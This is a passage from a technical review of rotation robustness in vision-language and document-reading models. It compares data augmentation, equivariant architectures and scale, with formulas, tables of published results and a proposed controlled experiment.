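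Adding transformed copies of training examples is called augmentation. Some developers of document models now routinely rotate their training pages, which suggests that they find it useful, but they report little about how much it helps. The fine-tuning experiments are better controlled, but they mostly taught models to name a transformation, which is a different skill from reading a transformed page.

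### The training objective

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters θ to make the average loss on the training examples small. With augmentation, the average also runs over rotations:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,q,a)}\;\mathbb{E}_{g\sim\mu}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(gx, q),\; \rho_q(g)\,a\big)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, q is a question about it, and a is the correct answer. The rotation g is drawn from a distribution μ that the developer chooses, and ρ_q(g)a is the correct answer to q after the image is rotated by g. The loss ℓ is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that answer.

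The training program draws a new angle each time it uses an image. If it goes through the data nine times, the model sees the restaurant receipt at nine different tilts. Augmentation adds no computation after training, whereas group averaging runs the model on several rotated copies of the image for every answer.

It also guarantees less. Even if the loss fell to zero, so that the model responded correctly to every training image at every angle μ covers, it could still fail on new images or at other angles. Drawing angles between −15° and 15°, for example, adds no sideways pages to the training data. Drawing evenly from the full circle leaves only one page in 36 within 5° of upright, although most pages in use are upright. A common compromise is to leave many of the examples unrotated.

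Rotation can give images that look the same different labels. Suppose the training data contains equal numbers of isolated 6s and 9s, and the program turns half of them upside down without changing the labels. Half of the images that look like a 9 are then labeled "6", so the best a model can do is give each answer a probability of 50%, and it can no longer read an isolated upright 9. If the program turned only 5% of them, a model that read each digit as it appeared would still be right 95% of the time. Other text on the same line removes the ambiguity, so the problem mainly affects small crops such as page numbers and single table cells.

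### What must happen to the label

When the program rotates an image, it must keep invariant labels unchanged and update equivariant ones. The box in the table below comes from a sample output of the document model in *MinerU-Diffusion* (Dong, Niu and colleagues, 2026). The box gives the upper left and lower right corners of a title, apparently in thousandths of the page's width and height.

| Task | Upright | Quarter turn clockwise | Half turn |
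|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe the total | 77.83 | 77.83 | 77.83 |
| Locate the title | (130, 71), (368, 102) | (898, 130), (929, 368) | (632, 898), (870, 929) |
| Describe the cup's position | Left of the plate | Above the plate | Right of the plate |
| Name the rotation | Upright | 90° clockwise | Upside down |

The quarter turn moves a point (x, y) to (1000 − y, x), and the half turn moves it to (1000 − x, 1000 − y). A program can apply these rules to millions of boxes. Small tilts are harder to handle, because upright rectangles fit tilted blocks poorly. If a square page is tilted by 10°, more than half of the box around this title would cover blank paper or other text.

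Sentences about position are harder to update than boxes. If "left" refers to the picture, "The cup is left of the plate" becomes false after a half turn, so rotating photographs without changing their captions puts false statements in the training data. After a 45° clockwise turn, the cup is both above and to the left of the plate, and a yes-or-no question about "left" has no clear answer. Questions about the original scene avoid both problems, but their wording must make clear which meaning of "left" applies. Otherwise, different parts of the training data will use the word in incompatible ways.

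Even a transcription can become wrong when the image is rotated. If the program turns the 480 by 800 receipt by 20° and keeps the original frame, the lower right corner of the paper falls 58 pixels below the edge of the image. The label still includes any words that were cut off. Training on such examples rewards the model for producing text that isn't in the image, which is a problem for a model that extracts data from invoices. Enlarging the frame avoids this but often makes the print smaller.

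### How unchanged captions can remove orientation

Giving a rotated image the same label as the original is right for transcription, but it may also teach the encoder to discard the angle. In CLIP, for example, training pulls the vectors of an upright photograph and its sideways copy towards the vector of their shared caption. This doesn't necessarily remove the angle completely, because CLIP scores an image against a caption by taking the dot product of their vectors, each of length 1, and dividing it by a small constant.

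Suppose the encoder nevertheless stores the angle, in a direction w that is perpendicular to every caption vector. If u₀ is the image vector without the angle, the new vector is

$$u = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\;u_0 + \varepsilon\, w$$

where ε is the amount of angle information. The factor in front of u₀ is necessary to keep the length at 1, and it reduces every caption's score in the same proportion. If the right caption led the best wrong one by 10, the lead falls to 8.7 when ε = 0.5 but only to 9.95 when ε = 0.1. Training therefore discourages a large angle component and hardly penalises a small one. This would fit the probe results, in which a simple classifier could still read the angle from vectors that changed fairly little under rotation.

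The loss also applies only to the vector that summarizes the whole image. A language model usually receives the patch vectors, which may keep more information about the angle.

Many transformations seem to have little effect on CLIP's image vectors, even without rotation or skew augmentation. In *Visual data-type understanding does not emerge from scaling vision-language models*, Udandarao, Burg and colleagues (2023) altered pictures of animals in 27 ways, including rotating them, adding noise and redrawing them as cartoons. On a two-dimensional map of CLIP's image vectors, the pictures clustered by animal and mostly not by alteration, although the only augmentation in CLIP's training was random cropping. Such a map mainly shows the largest differences between vectors, so the vectors could still contain a smaller component that encodes the rotation angle.

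A developer could help a model retain orientation by pairing the same rotated training image with both "What is the total?" and "Which way up is this page?" Biswas and Talukdar asked for invariant representations, but training on both kinds of question is more likely to produce invariant answers while preserving information about the angle.

### What developers of document models do

Distorting pages is different from rotating them. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained *LOCR*, a model that converts academic papers into formatted text, on about 126,000 pages. They applied blur, noise, compression, thickened or thinned strokes, grid distortion and elastic distortion, each with a certain probability, but list no rotation. Grid distortion lays a grid over the page and shifts its nodes, while elastic distortion bends the page smoothly at random.

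These distortions tilt short stretches of text but leave the page as a whole upright. If two neighbouring nodes are 100 pixels apart and move 5 pixels in opposite vertical directions, the print between them slopes by 5.7°. A label and an amount at opposite ends of a 1,000-pixel line would still differ in height by no more than about 10 pixels. Turning the whole page by 5.7° would make that difference 99 pixels, or three lines of print. Training on local distortion may therefore help a model recognise slanted characters without teaching it to pair labels with distant amounts, the step that failed on tilted receipts.

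LOCR also predicts the position of the next word, so a distorted page needs new positions. Sun and colleagues add random noise to the boxes, with a standard deviation of half the side length, so that the model tolerates imprecise positions. For a word 60 pixels wide, the standard deviation is 30 pixels, which is more than a mild distortion would move the word.

Dong and colleagues rotated training pages for MinerU-Diffusion, a 2.5-billion-parameter model that fills in many tokens of a page's text at once instead of writing them one by one. They started from an existing vision encoder and language model and trained in several stages.

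| Stage | Training data | Examples | Passes through the data | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, projector only | General images with text | 550,000 | 1 | No |
| Alignment, whole model | General images with text | 739,000 | 1 | No |
| Main document training | Layout and text recognition | 6.9 million | 9 | Yes |
| Difficult documents | Layout and text recognition | 630,000 | 4 | Yes |

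The geometric augmentation consists of scaling, grid distortion and rotation. Dong and colleagues combine it with blur and changes to the background and colours. They took these categories from MinerU2.5, the earlier model that also supplied their training data, and they adjust the strength and frequency to the task. They don't state the range of rotation angles, so we can't tell which pages the model should be able to read. A range of ±2° would imitate a careless scan, while ±45° would cover most tilted photographs.

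Dong and colleagues exempt layout detection from geometric augmentation, as MinerU2.5 does, because moving the page would change the correct boxes. A program can recalculate those boxes, as the title above shows, exactly for quarter turns and loosely for small tilts. The exemption avoids loose boxes, but it also means that the augmentation never gives the layout stage a rotated page. That stage comes first, so even a model that reads tilted crops well can't recover a line that the layout stage has cut off.

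Layout is the weaker stage even on ordinary pages. MinerU-Diffusion scored 88.94 when it found the blocks itself and 93.37 when Dong and colleagues supplied the correct ones. For MinerU2.5, the scores were 90.67 and 93.44. If its successor, MinerU2.5-Pro, kept the same exemption, that could be another reason for its large loss on skewed photographs. This is a guess, since the skew benchmark doesn't score the stages separately.

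To measure the benefit of training on rotated pages, researchers would need to train a second model on the same pages with the same blur, shadows and colour changes but no geometric augmentation, then test both models on tilted pages. Dong and colleagues compared decoding, attention and the order of the training stages, but not augmentation. PaddleOCR-VL 1.5 scored better on skewed pages than the earlier version, but it used a different layout detector, so the improvement doesn't isolate the benefit of rotation either.

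### Fine-tuning a model to name the angle

Niu and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning could teach Qwen2.5-VL-7B to recognise how a photograph had been rotated. They trained it on 1,000 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and tested it on the 300 pictures in RotBench's larger set. They didn't train it on pictures from RotBench's own source because that source contains near-duplicates, which would have inflated the scores.

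Their method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves each chosen weight matrix W fixed and trains a small addition to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

B has only r columns and A has only r rows. Niu and colleagues used r = 8 and α = 32. With r = 8, adapting a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix means training 16,000 numbers instead of a million, which is why many organisations can afford it.

Accuracy on upright pictures stayed high throughout training. On upside-down pictures, it rose from 0.05 before training to about 0.8. On sideways pictures, it oscillated, and whenever it rose for one of the two rotations, 90° and 270°, it fell for the other. Niu and colleagues suggest that training was moving between two local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves, and that the vision encoder may not represent the difference between the two rotations well enough.

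The oscillation could have a simpler cause. Suppose the model recognises that a picture is sideways but can't tell the direction, and gives the answer "90°" a probability s and "270°" a probability 1 − s. With equal numbers of both, the average loss is

$$L(s) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln s - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-s)$$

This loss has a single minimum, at s = 0.5. Niu and colleagues' tests take the model's most probable answer, so the model would label every sideways picture "90°" at s = 0.51 and "270°" at s = 0.49. The loss at either value is only 0.0002 above the minimum, and a batch with slightly more pictures of one kind could move s from one side of 0.5 to the other. Accuracy would then swing widely without the model learning anything about direction. Plotting the probabilities instead of the accuracy would show whether this happened.

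A limit in the encoder is possible but doesn't fit well with other results. Linear regressions have recovered the orientation of whole photographs from the same model's encoder. Goswami and colleagues' classifier also learned to tell the four orientations of a page apart, although documents offer clearer clues than photographs. Niu and colleagues' training run was also short. If each of the 1,000 photographs appeared in all four positions, two passes would cover 8,000 images, or 250 updates in batches of 32. The upside-down score levelled off only after about 7,000 images. The experiment shows that a short fine-tuning run didn't teach direction, but a longer one still might.

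We also learn little about reading from this experiment. Niu and colleagues trained the model to give a different answer at each angle, but a model meant to read the total on a sideways receipt would be trained to give the same answer at every angle. They draw this distinction themselves, and they didn't test whether fine-tuning made the model better or worse at answering other questions about rotated images.

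### Naming the transformation in the caption

Udandarao and colleagues also tried to teach models about transformations by naming them in the captions. They altered images from several collections and wrote captions such as "This is a cartoon image of a dog." They trained on eight of the 27 transformations and used the other 19 to test whether the skill carried over.

The models were scored by informedness. For each alteration, informedness is the share of images with that alteration that the model labels correctly, minus the share of other images that it wrongly gives the same label. A model that called every image "rotated" would score 1 − 1 = 0 for rotation. The table shows average informedness for a version of CLIP on the artificially generated test images.

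| Training | Eight trained alterations | 19 other alterations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.451 | 0.457 |
| Ordinary captions, image encoder frozen | 0.354 | 0.465 |
| New captions, whole model trained | 0.669 | 0.392 |
| New captions, image encoder frozen | 0.777 | 0.469 |
| New captions, text encoder frozen | 0.780 | 0.370 |

Naming alterations in the training captions clearly helped with those alterations. The gain was almost as large when the image encoder was frozen and only the text encoder was trained. Freezing the image encoder left CLIP's image vectors unchanged, so they must already have contained much of the necessary information. This counts against one of Udandarao and colleagues' own explanations, that the image vectors lack information about alterations. On natural photographs, training with the image encoder frozen gave a smaller but still substantial gain, from 0.440 to 0.654.

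Hardly any of this carried over to the other 19 alterations. Scores on those fell whenever the image encoder was trained on the new captions alone. They rose slightly, from 0.457 to 0.469, when the encoder was frozen, but ordinary captions produced nearly the same rise. A developer who fine-tunes a model on rotated pages therefore shouldn't expect it to improve on perspective distortion or creases, and should check that it hasn't become worse at them.

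The method worked much less well on Otter, a vision-language model that writes text. Udandarao and colleagues kept its vision encoder frozen and trained the layers connecting it to the language model, along with a few others. On the eight trained alterations, informedness rose from 0.051 to between 0.088 and 0.120. They describe this as up to a two-fold improvement, but the scores are still close to zero. Training on the new captions alone also lowered the score on the other alterations from 0.180 to 0.061. When they mixed in ordinary captioned photographs, it fell only to 0.168.

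All these scores are averages over several alterations, so they don't show how well the models learned to recognise rotation in particular.

### Pre-training or fine-tuning

Biswas and Talukdar recommended pre-training because they expected what the model learned there to carry over to later tasks. The most relevant evidence is only a correlation. Udandarao and colleagues searched LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion images with English captions, for captions with words describing each alteration. They checked 100 of the results for each by hand to see whether the image showed it. Models tended to be better at recognising alterations that were more common in this data, with a rank correlation of 0.56 on the generated pictures and 0.49 on the natural ones, where 1 would mean that the rankings by frequency and by recognition matched exactly. Rotation was among the scarce alterations.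 But common alterations such as cartoons and sketches may be easier to recognise anyway, so the correlation doesn't prove that adding rotated images would help.

Dong and colleagues' document training falls between pre-training and fine-tuning. It used nine passes over 6.9 million examples, far more than most fine-tuning, but it started from an encoder and a language model that others had already pre-trained. If it does make the model robust to rotation, a developer doesn't have to start from scratch, contrary to what Biswas and Talukdar's wording implies.

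Fine-tuning on a few pages can greatly improve how accurately a model reads. *Design Considerations in Low-Resource Archival OCR* (Wright, Ma and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned GLM-OCR, a 0.9-billion-parameter model, on documents in Lakota, a Native American language written with many accents and other marks. The model learned to correct its own first transcription using the image. Training on about 35 pages lowered the character error rate from 17.1% to 3.9%, and training on nine pages worked nearly as well. But the model could already recognise the basic letters and mostly had to learn the marks, so learning to follow a tilted line across a page may take more examples.

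Wright and colleagues also tried AutoAugment, a ready-made set of image changes that includes rotation, shear, and changes of colour and contrast. The error rate rose from 3.87% to 3.94%, or by about 32 characters out of 45,493, so augmentation did almost no harm to how well the model read ordinary scans. They didn't test the model on tilted scans, so it is unknown whether augmentation helped with those.

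For an accounting firm that wants to adapt a finished model, these results suggest training on a mix of upright and rotated pages, along with some examples of the model's other tasks. They don't show whether the firm also needs to train the image encoder. CLIP learned to name alterations with its image encoder frozen, but labeling an image "rotated" requires one fact about the whole image, while reading a tilted table depends on the relative positions of hundreds of tokens.

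### Characters that rarely appear rotated

A model that has learned to read rotated English may not be able to read a rotated script it has rarely seen. Zhou and colleagues (2022) studied this kind of transfer in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* They trained image classifiers on datasets where some classes had many examples and others few, but the same kinds of transformation affected all classes. The classifiers were much less invariant to these transformations on the rare classes. Balancing the data during training didn't remove the difference, which suggests that the networks had learned much of their invariance separately for each class.

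*On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (Perin and Deny, 2024) gives a theoretical reason why a network that sees some classes at every rotation can still fail on rotations missing from its training images of other classes. Roughly speaking, an ordinary network judges a new image by its similarity to training images, so it succeeds on an unseen rotation only if the image is more similar to other views of the same object than to views of different ones. A 7 turned by 20° still resembles an upright 7, but a 7 turned by 180° may resemble an L more. The theory applies to extremely wide networks, but experiments on rotated digits showed the same failure in networks of ordinary size, including vision transformers. Perin and Deny conclude that standard networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that isn't built into their architecture.

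Augmentation can still help with rare examples, because a program can rotate them too. If a character occurs ten times in the training data, turning each example in steps of 10° produces 360 images, although they still show only ten specimens of handwriting or print. Augmentation does not solve the problem for scripts, symbols and layouts that are missing from the augmented data. Goswami and colleagues' orientation classifier had this problem on pages in Indian languages when they trained it only on English documents. MinerU-Diffusion's training data is mostly Chinese and English, so its ability to read other scripts at an angle is doubtful.

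### Average angles and the worst angle

The augmented objective averages over angles, and a low average can hide failures at particular ones. Suppose a model reads each page correctly at 35 of 36 angles but fails at one, which differs from page to page. Its average accuracy is 97%, yet there isn't a single page that it reads correctly at every angle. To prevent such failures, a developer can minimise the loss at the worst angle in a chosen set S:

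$$L_{\text{worst}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,q,a)}\Big[\max_{g\in S}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(gx,q),\; \rho_q(g)\,a\big)\Big]$$

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom and colleagues (2019) tested image classifiers on rotations of up to 30° combined with small shifts, searching for the worst combination for each image. Training on random rotations and shifts gave only limited protection against that search. They got better results by drawing ten random combinations for each training image and training on the one with the highest loss. Taking a vote over the predictions for several randomly transformed copies of each test image helped further.

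Drawing ten angles instead of one makes a rare failure much easier to find. In the example with 36 angles, a single random draw has a 2.8% chance of hitting the bad angle, while ten independent draws have about a 25% chance of hitting it at least once. Choosing each training image then takes ten runs of the model, which is practical for a small classifier but requires a lot of computation when training a vision-language model on millions of pages.

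Whether this is worthwhile depends on where the angles come from. For most offices, average performance over realistic tilts is the right measure, because an invoice usually arrives once, at an angle nobody chose. The worst angle matters when somebody can choose the tilt to cause an error, such as a supplier who wants an amount misread. It also matters when a slightly crooked camera photographs every page at the same angle, because a weakness at that angle then affects the whole archive.

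## Which matters more: architecture, augmentation or scale?

Nobody appears to have compared all three remedies on the same vision-language model. The direct comparisons use simpler systems, mostly image classifiers. There, an architecture with built-in symmetry usually beats an ordinary one trained with augmentation, though sometimes by only a few points, and its advantage is largest when training data are scarce. Training an ordinary network on a very large dataset also makes it much more robust, but making the network bigger doesn't always help much.

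### Why symmetry saves data

An invariant model has fewer possible rules to choose from than an ordinary one, so it should need fewer examples to find the right one. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, calculated the exact benefit for a simple case. Their model multiplies each of an image's d pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. Training picks the weights with the smallest squared error on n examples. They then average this predictor over all the rotations in a group. If n is greater than d + 1, averaging lowers the expected squared error on new images by

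$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\frac{\dim A}{n-d-1}$$

Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels, and dim A is the number of independent weight patterns that average to zero over the rotations.

An image of 2 × 2 pixels has d = 4. A quarter turn moves each pixel to the next corner, so a predictor that is invariant to the four right-angle rotations must give all four pixels the same weight. That leaves one free weight, and dim A is 4 − 1 = 3. With 25 examples and a noise variance of 1, label noise adds 4/(25 − 4 − 1) = 0.20 to the ordinary predictor's expected error. Averaging over the rotations removes 3/20 = 0.15, or three quarters of that. A predictor built with a single shared weight would need only seven examples to do as well as the ordinary one does with 25, because 1/(7 − 1 − 1) is also 0.20. The proportions are similar for larger images. Quarter turns sort the pixels of a 16 × 16 greyscale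 patch into 64 sets of four, which leaves 64 free weights out of 256.

The theorem assumes that the correct answer is an invariant linear function of the pixels, and that the pixel values are independent and normally distributed. Neural networks aren't linear, but for documents the more important assumption is that every orientation is equally common. Suppose a predictor is exactly right on upright pages and off by 1 at the other three orientations. Averaging its predictions over all four gives an error of 0.75 on every page, or a squared error of 0.56. If the orientations are equally common, this improves on the original predictor's mean squared error of 0.75. If 95% of pages are upright, the original predictor's mean squared error is only 0.05, and averaging makes it about 11 times as large.

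The linear case also gives no reason to prefer architecture to augmentation. If the training set contains all four rotations of every image with the same label, every corner is equally informative, so least squares gives all four pixels the same weight. This produces the same predictor as the restricted model, although training has to process four times as many images. Any further advantage for the architecture must come from something the linear case leaves out, such as the difficulty of training a large network or limits on training time.

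### A physics test at equal compute

In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) compared an ordinary transformer with one that is equivariant to rotations, shifts and reflections in three dimensions, varying the amounts of data and computation separately. The task involves no images. Each model receives the shapes and positions of three to ten solid objects at two moments and predicts where the objects will be at a third, after they have fallen or collided.

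With a fixed amount of computation, the equivariant transformer had a clear lead, which widened with fewer distinct training examples. Augmentation made up for a shortage of data but not of computation. It closed the gap when training repeated the same examples thousands of times, because each repetition showed them in a new orientation. When every example appeared only once, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant model stayed ahead.

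To measure the second effect, Brehmer and colleagues varied the training budget C from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, with practically unlimited data. They fitted these curves to the lowest loss at each budget:

$$L_{\text{ordinary}} = \frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}}, \qquad L_{\text{equivariant}} = \frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}$$

The equivariant model's loss was about half the ordinary transformer's throughout. By the first formula, the ordinary transformer would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its loss.

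Whether this lead would last at much larger budgets is uncertain. According to the formulas, the ratio of the two losses is 2.3 at the smallest budget tested and 1.8 at the largest. At 10²⁵ operations, which the paper gives as roughly the budget of the largest language models at the time, the ratio would be 1.2. But the uncertainty ranges of the two exponents overlap, so the ratio may not be shrinking. The 1.2 figure is also an extrapolation to a million times the largest budget tested.

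Comparing models by operation count also favors the equivariant model. Brehmer and colleagues report that two models with the same count could differ tenfold in training time, and that their equivariant code used the processors less efficiently. Ten times the computation would lower the ordinary transformer's loss by a factor of 1.85, nearly enough to erase the equivariant model's lead.

This experiment differs greatly from a vision-language model reading a receipt. The physics model receives exact coordinates, so no pixel grid blurs its input. The laws of motion also have no preferred direction once gravity is part of the input, whereas a printed page has a right way up, which a model can use.

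### Photographs and digits

*Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026) comes closer, since its task is classifying photographs into 100 categories. It compares two Mamba networks, which read the patches of an image in sequence and keep a running summary instead of using attention. One is ordinary and the other is equivariant to quarter turns. Both were trained with four strengths of rotation augmentation, from none to random rotations over the full circle.

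With the strongest augmentation, the ordinary network's accuracy ranged from 85.0% to 86.5% across the quarter turns. Its accuracy on upright photographs was 86.5%, down from 88.0% without augmentation. The equivariant network scored between 88.4% and 88.6% at every strength of augmentation. Architecture therefore mattered more in this test, but augmentation alone left a gap of only 1.5 points between the best and worst quarter turns. The test also favored the equivariant network, because it used only the angles at which that network is exactly equivariant. A test at 20° would have been more relevant to tilted pages.

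*Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) compares classifiers on datasets that range from fewer than 100 training images per class to more than 2,000. Rotating the training images by up to 30° usually lowered accuracy on unrotated images. Equivariance helped most on the small datasets, for both a convolutional network and a transformer. The equivariant transformer also needed 1.7 times fewer operations and 9.5 times fewer parameters than the ordinary one. The greater benefit on small datasets matches the theory and the physics experiment, but it is less relevant to a large vision-language model, which trains on many millions of images.

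Ordinary networks also learn some equivariance without being built for it. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured how quickly a classifier's output f changes as the image x starts to rotate:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left\| \frac{d}{d\theta}\, f(R_\theta x)\Big|_{\theta=0} \right\|^2$$

R_θ is the rotation by θ, and the researchers divided the result by the number of outputs. They tested 410 published classifiers this way and made similar measurements for shifts and shears. More accurate classifiers were also more stable, and transformers were as stable as convolutional networks of the same accuracy. A larger model, a larger training set or a better training recipe could improve stability under small shifts more than adding a filter designed for that purpose.

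The derivative describes only the start of a rotation. A classifier can be stable near 0° and still fail at 90°, so these results don't show that scale makes models robust to sideways pages. The classifiers were also less stable on medical images, which looked unlike their training data, and convolutional networks had no advantage over transformers on those images.

For larger angles, Gruver and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on rotated MNIST, a set of handwritten digits rotated by random angles from 0 to 360 degrees. Zaheer and colleagues used the same benchmark to compare augmentation with equivariance in very small networks, so both papers' results fit in one table.

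| Network | What it relies on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer | Neither remedy | 81.3% |
| Small vision transformer | Augmentation | 91.7% |
| Zaheer and colleagues, not rotation-equivariant | Attention combined with convolutions | 96.0% |
| Zaheer and colleagues, eight orientations | Equivariance | 98.9% |
| Gruver and colleagues | Large-scale pre-training | 98.9% |
| E(2)-CNN | Equivariance, with steerable filters | 99.3% |

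Equivariance accounts for only about three of the seven points by which the equivariant network beats augmentation, because the same design without rotational equivariance reached 96.0%. Even the networks in the first and third rows trained on rotated digits, so the dataset is itself a form of augmentation.

The pretrained transformer has no built-in knowledge of rotation, but it did as well as the small equivariant network. It is far larger and had already learned from many photographs, so scale can substitute for architecture when the training data include the rotations in the test. However, the task was to name one centred digit, which is much easier than reading a receipt.

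### Objects in unusual poses

In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) tested 38 image classifiers on computer-generated pictures of 17 objects, such as a fire engine and a park bench. They mostly turned the object in three dimensions, so that a truck might stand on its nose, and left the background upright. Accuracy fell by 29.5 points on average compared with upright objects, and by at least 14.5 points for every classifier. Architecture, training objective and augmentation had little effect on the size of the drop.

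This finding is weaker evidence about the two remedies than it seems. The architectures were ordinary convolutional networks, transformers and similar designs, and none of those listed had built-in handling of rotation. Rotating flat pictures can't show a network the underside of a truck, so this kind of augmentation could hardly have prepared the classifiers for most of these poses.

In a second test from the same study, Abbas and Deny rotated whole pictures, background included, which is closer to what happens in a sideways photograph. Classifiers trained with a method called Noisy Student were very robust, and they suggest this is because the method includes rotated and sheared training images. Augmentation may therefore work well for the kind of rotation it imitates and much less well for others.

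The size of the training set mattered more for the three-dimensional poses. A Noisy Student network trained on 300 million images had the smallest drop, 14.5 points. But SWAG, a family of networks trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, did no better. SWAG's only augmentations were cropping and flipping, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of data size from that of augmentation.

For most networks, the chance of recognising an object that was both rotated and shrunk was close to the product of the chances for each change alone. A network that recognised 80% of rotated objects and 90% of shrunken ones would recognise about 72% of objects that were both. If the same rule held for documents, a model would need high accuracy on each of tilt, creases and glare to read a photograph with all three.

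*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) later tested people and vision-language models as well as image classifiers. They saw 51 objects in upright and unusual poses and chose between two names for each. With unlimited time, people chose correctly for 98.9% of the rotated objects. Gemini 1.5 Flash reached 97.7%, while the best of five image classifiers, a SWAG network, reached 70.1%. The GPT-4 and Claude models tested did much worse on rotated objects than on upright ones, so being a large vision-language model wasn't enough to make a model robust to rotation.

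The selection of images exaggerates the classifiers' disadvantage. Ollikka and colleagues chose almost half of the rotated pictures because another network had misidentified them, and they used that network's incorrect label as the wrong answer choice. On the remaining rotated pictures, SWAG scored 82% and people scored close to 100%.

People also needed time to recognise rotated objects. When they saw each picture for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, their accuracy dropped towards that of the classifiers. Ollikka and colleagues infer that people use additional mental processes for such objects. Longer reasoning does not seem to be enough for vision-language models, however. When Niu and colleagues asked models to reason step by step about sideways photographs, the models mostly made fewer errors at one angle but more at another.

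### Will scale solve the problem?

The best argument for scale is that it seems to have worked already. The strongest general models of 2026 lose less than half a point on photographs of tilted pages, and their developers probably didn't build rotation into the architecture. But they haven't published enough about their training to rule out augmentation. A larger model also isn't always necessary, since PaddleOCR-VL improved greatly on tilted pages between versions without a larger recogniser.

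Comparisons within one family of models better separate the effect of size from other causes, but their results conflict. Abbas and Deny tested two Noisy Student networks trained on the same 300 million images. The one with 480 million parameters was the most robust of all 38 classifiers, while the one with 66 million was no better than many networks trained on much smaller datasets. Nordström and colleagues roughly doubled the size of an ordinary vision transformer, but its loss on rotated photographs fell only from 13.4 to 12.6 points. If each further doubling saved another 0.8 points, eliminating the loss would take nearly 16 doublings, or about 55,000 times as many parameters. Two networks are too few to establish a trend, but the small improvement suggests that size alone probably won't be enough.

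The training data may explain the disagreement. Noisy Student training included rotated images, and the transformers' training didn't. A larger network can learn more from rotated examples, but only if its training data includes them. The two studies also used different kinds of rotation, so this explanation is a guess.

Qiu and colleagues tested two sizes of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL. The larger model was much better at recognising rotated photographs, but recognised only 14.5% of rotated sketches, compared with 4.5% for the smaller one. Testing two sizes isn't enough to show where the improvement would stop, so the results don't support their conclusion that the limitation is fundamental and not a consequence of model size. Size helped most with the kinds of pictures that were probably most common in the training data.

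### The missing experiment

A fair comparison would train one vision-language model in several versions, all with the same language model and the same original images:

| Version | Encoder | Training images | Correction before reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Ordinary | As collected, mostly upright | None |
| Straightening | Ordinary | As collected, mostly upright | Estimates the angle and turns the image |
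| Augmentation | Ordinary | Half rotated, tilted or distorted | None |
| Equivariance | Equivariant to quarter turns | As collected, mostly upright | None |
| Both | Equivariant to quarter turns | Half rotated, tilted or distorted | None |

The straightening version is the baseline plus a program that straightens each image first, so the experiment needs only four trained models. The fifth row matters because quarter-turn equivariance doesn't cover small tilts, which augmentation might handle. Researchers would have to train every encoder from scratch so that the ordinary versions don't benefit from a published encoder's earlier training.

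"Equal compute" needs a careful definition. The largest invariant transformer that Nordström and colleagues trained could process 61% more images than its ordinary counterpart with the same number of operations, but only 15% more with the same processor time. The researchers should report results for both measures. The language model usually accounts for much of the computation, so the difference between complete vision-language models would be smaller than either figure.

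Each version also needs its own balance between model size and length of training. In the physics experiment, the ordinary transformer benefited most from extra computation when most of it went into longer training, and the equivariant one when most of it went into a larger model. Fixing the size and training length could therefore favour one version by accident. To include scale in the comparison, the researchers could train every version with three amounts of computation, each ten times the last, and check whether the gaps between versions shrink.

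The test should use real photographs of printed pages at known angles over the full circle, including sideways and upside-down pages, which the Real5 benchmark leaves out. It should also include ordinary photographs, each with both invariant and equivariant questions. Some angles and scripts should be left out of the augmented training data to test whether the skill carries over to them. For receipts, the scoring should count misread characters, amounts matched with the wrong label, invented values and blanks separately.

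The number of pages determines how small a difference the test can detect. If two versions are each right on about 90% of n separate pages, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{n}}$$

With 1,800 pages, a difference of two percentage points between versions would just stand out from chance. Testing every version on the same pages would usually make the comparison more precise. The researchers should also train each version more than once, because two runs of the same version can differ by a point or two when only their random starting values differ.

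If the augmented version matched the equivariant one at every angle, a developer could keep the ordinary encoder and change only the data. If the baseline caught up with both as the budget grew, the largest models wouldn't need the data change either. All three are judged against the straightening version, but a trained model that only equals it on receipts could still be worth having if it answers more questions about photographs correctly.
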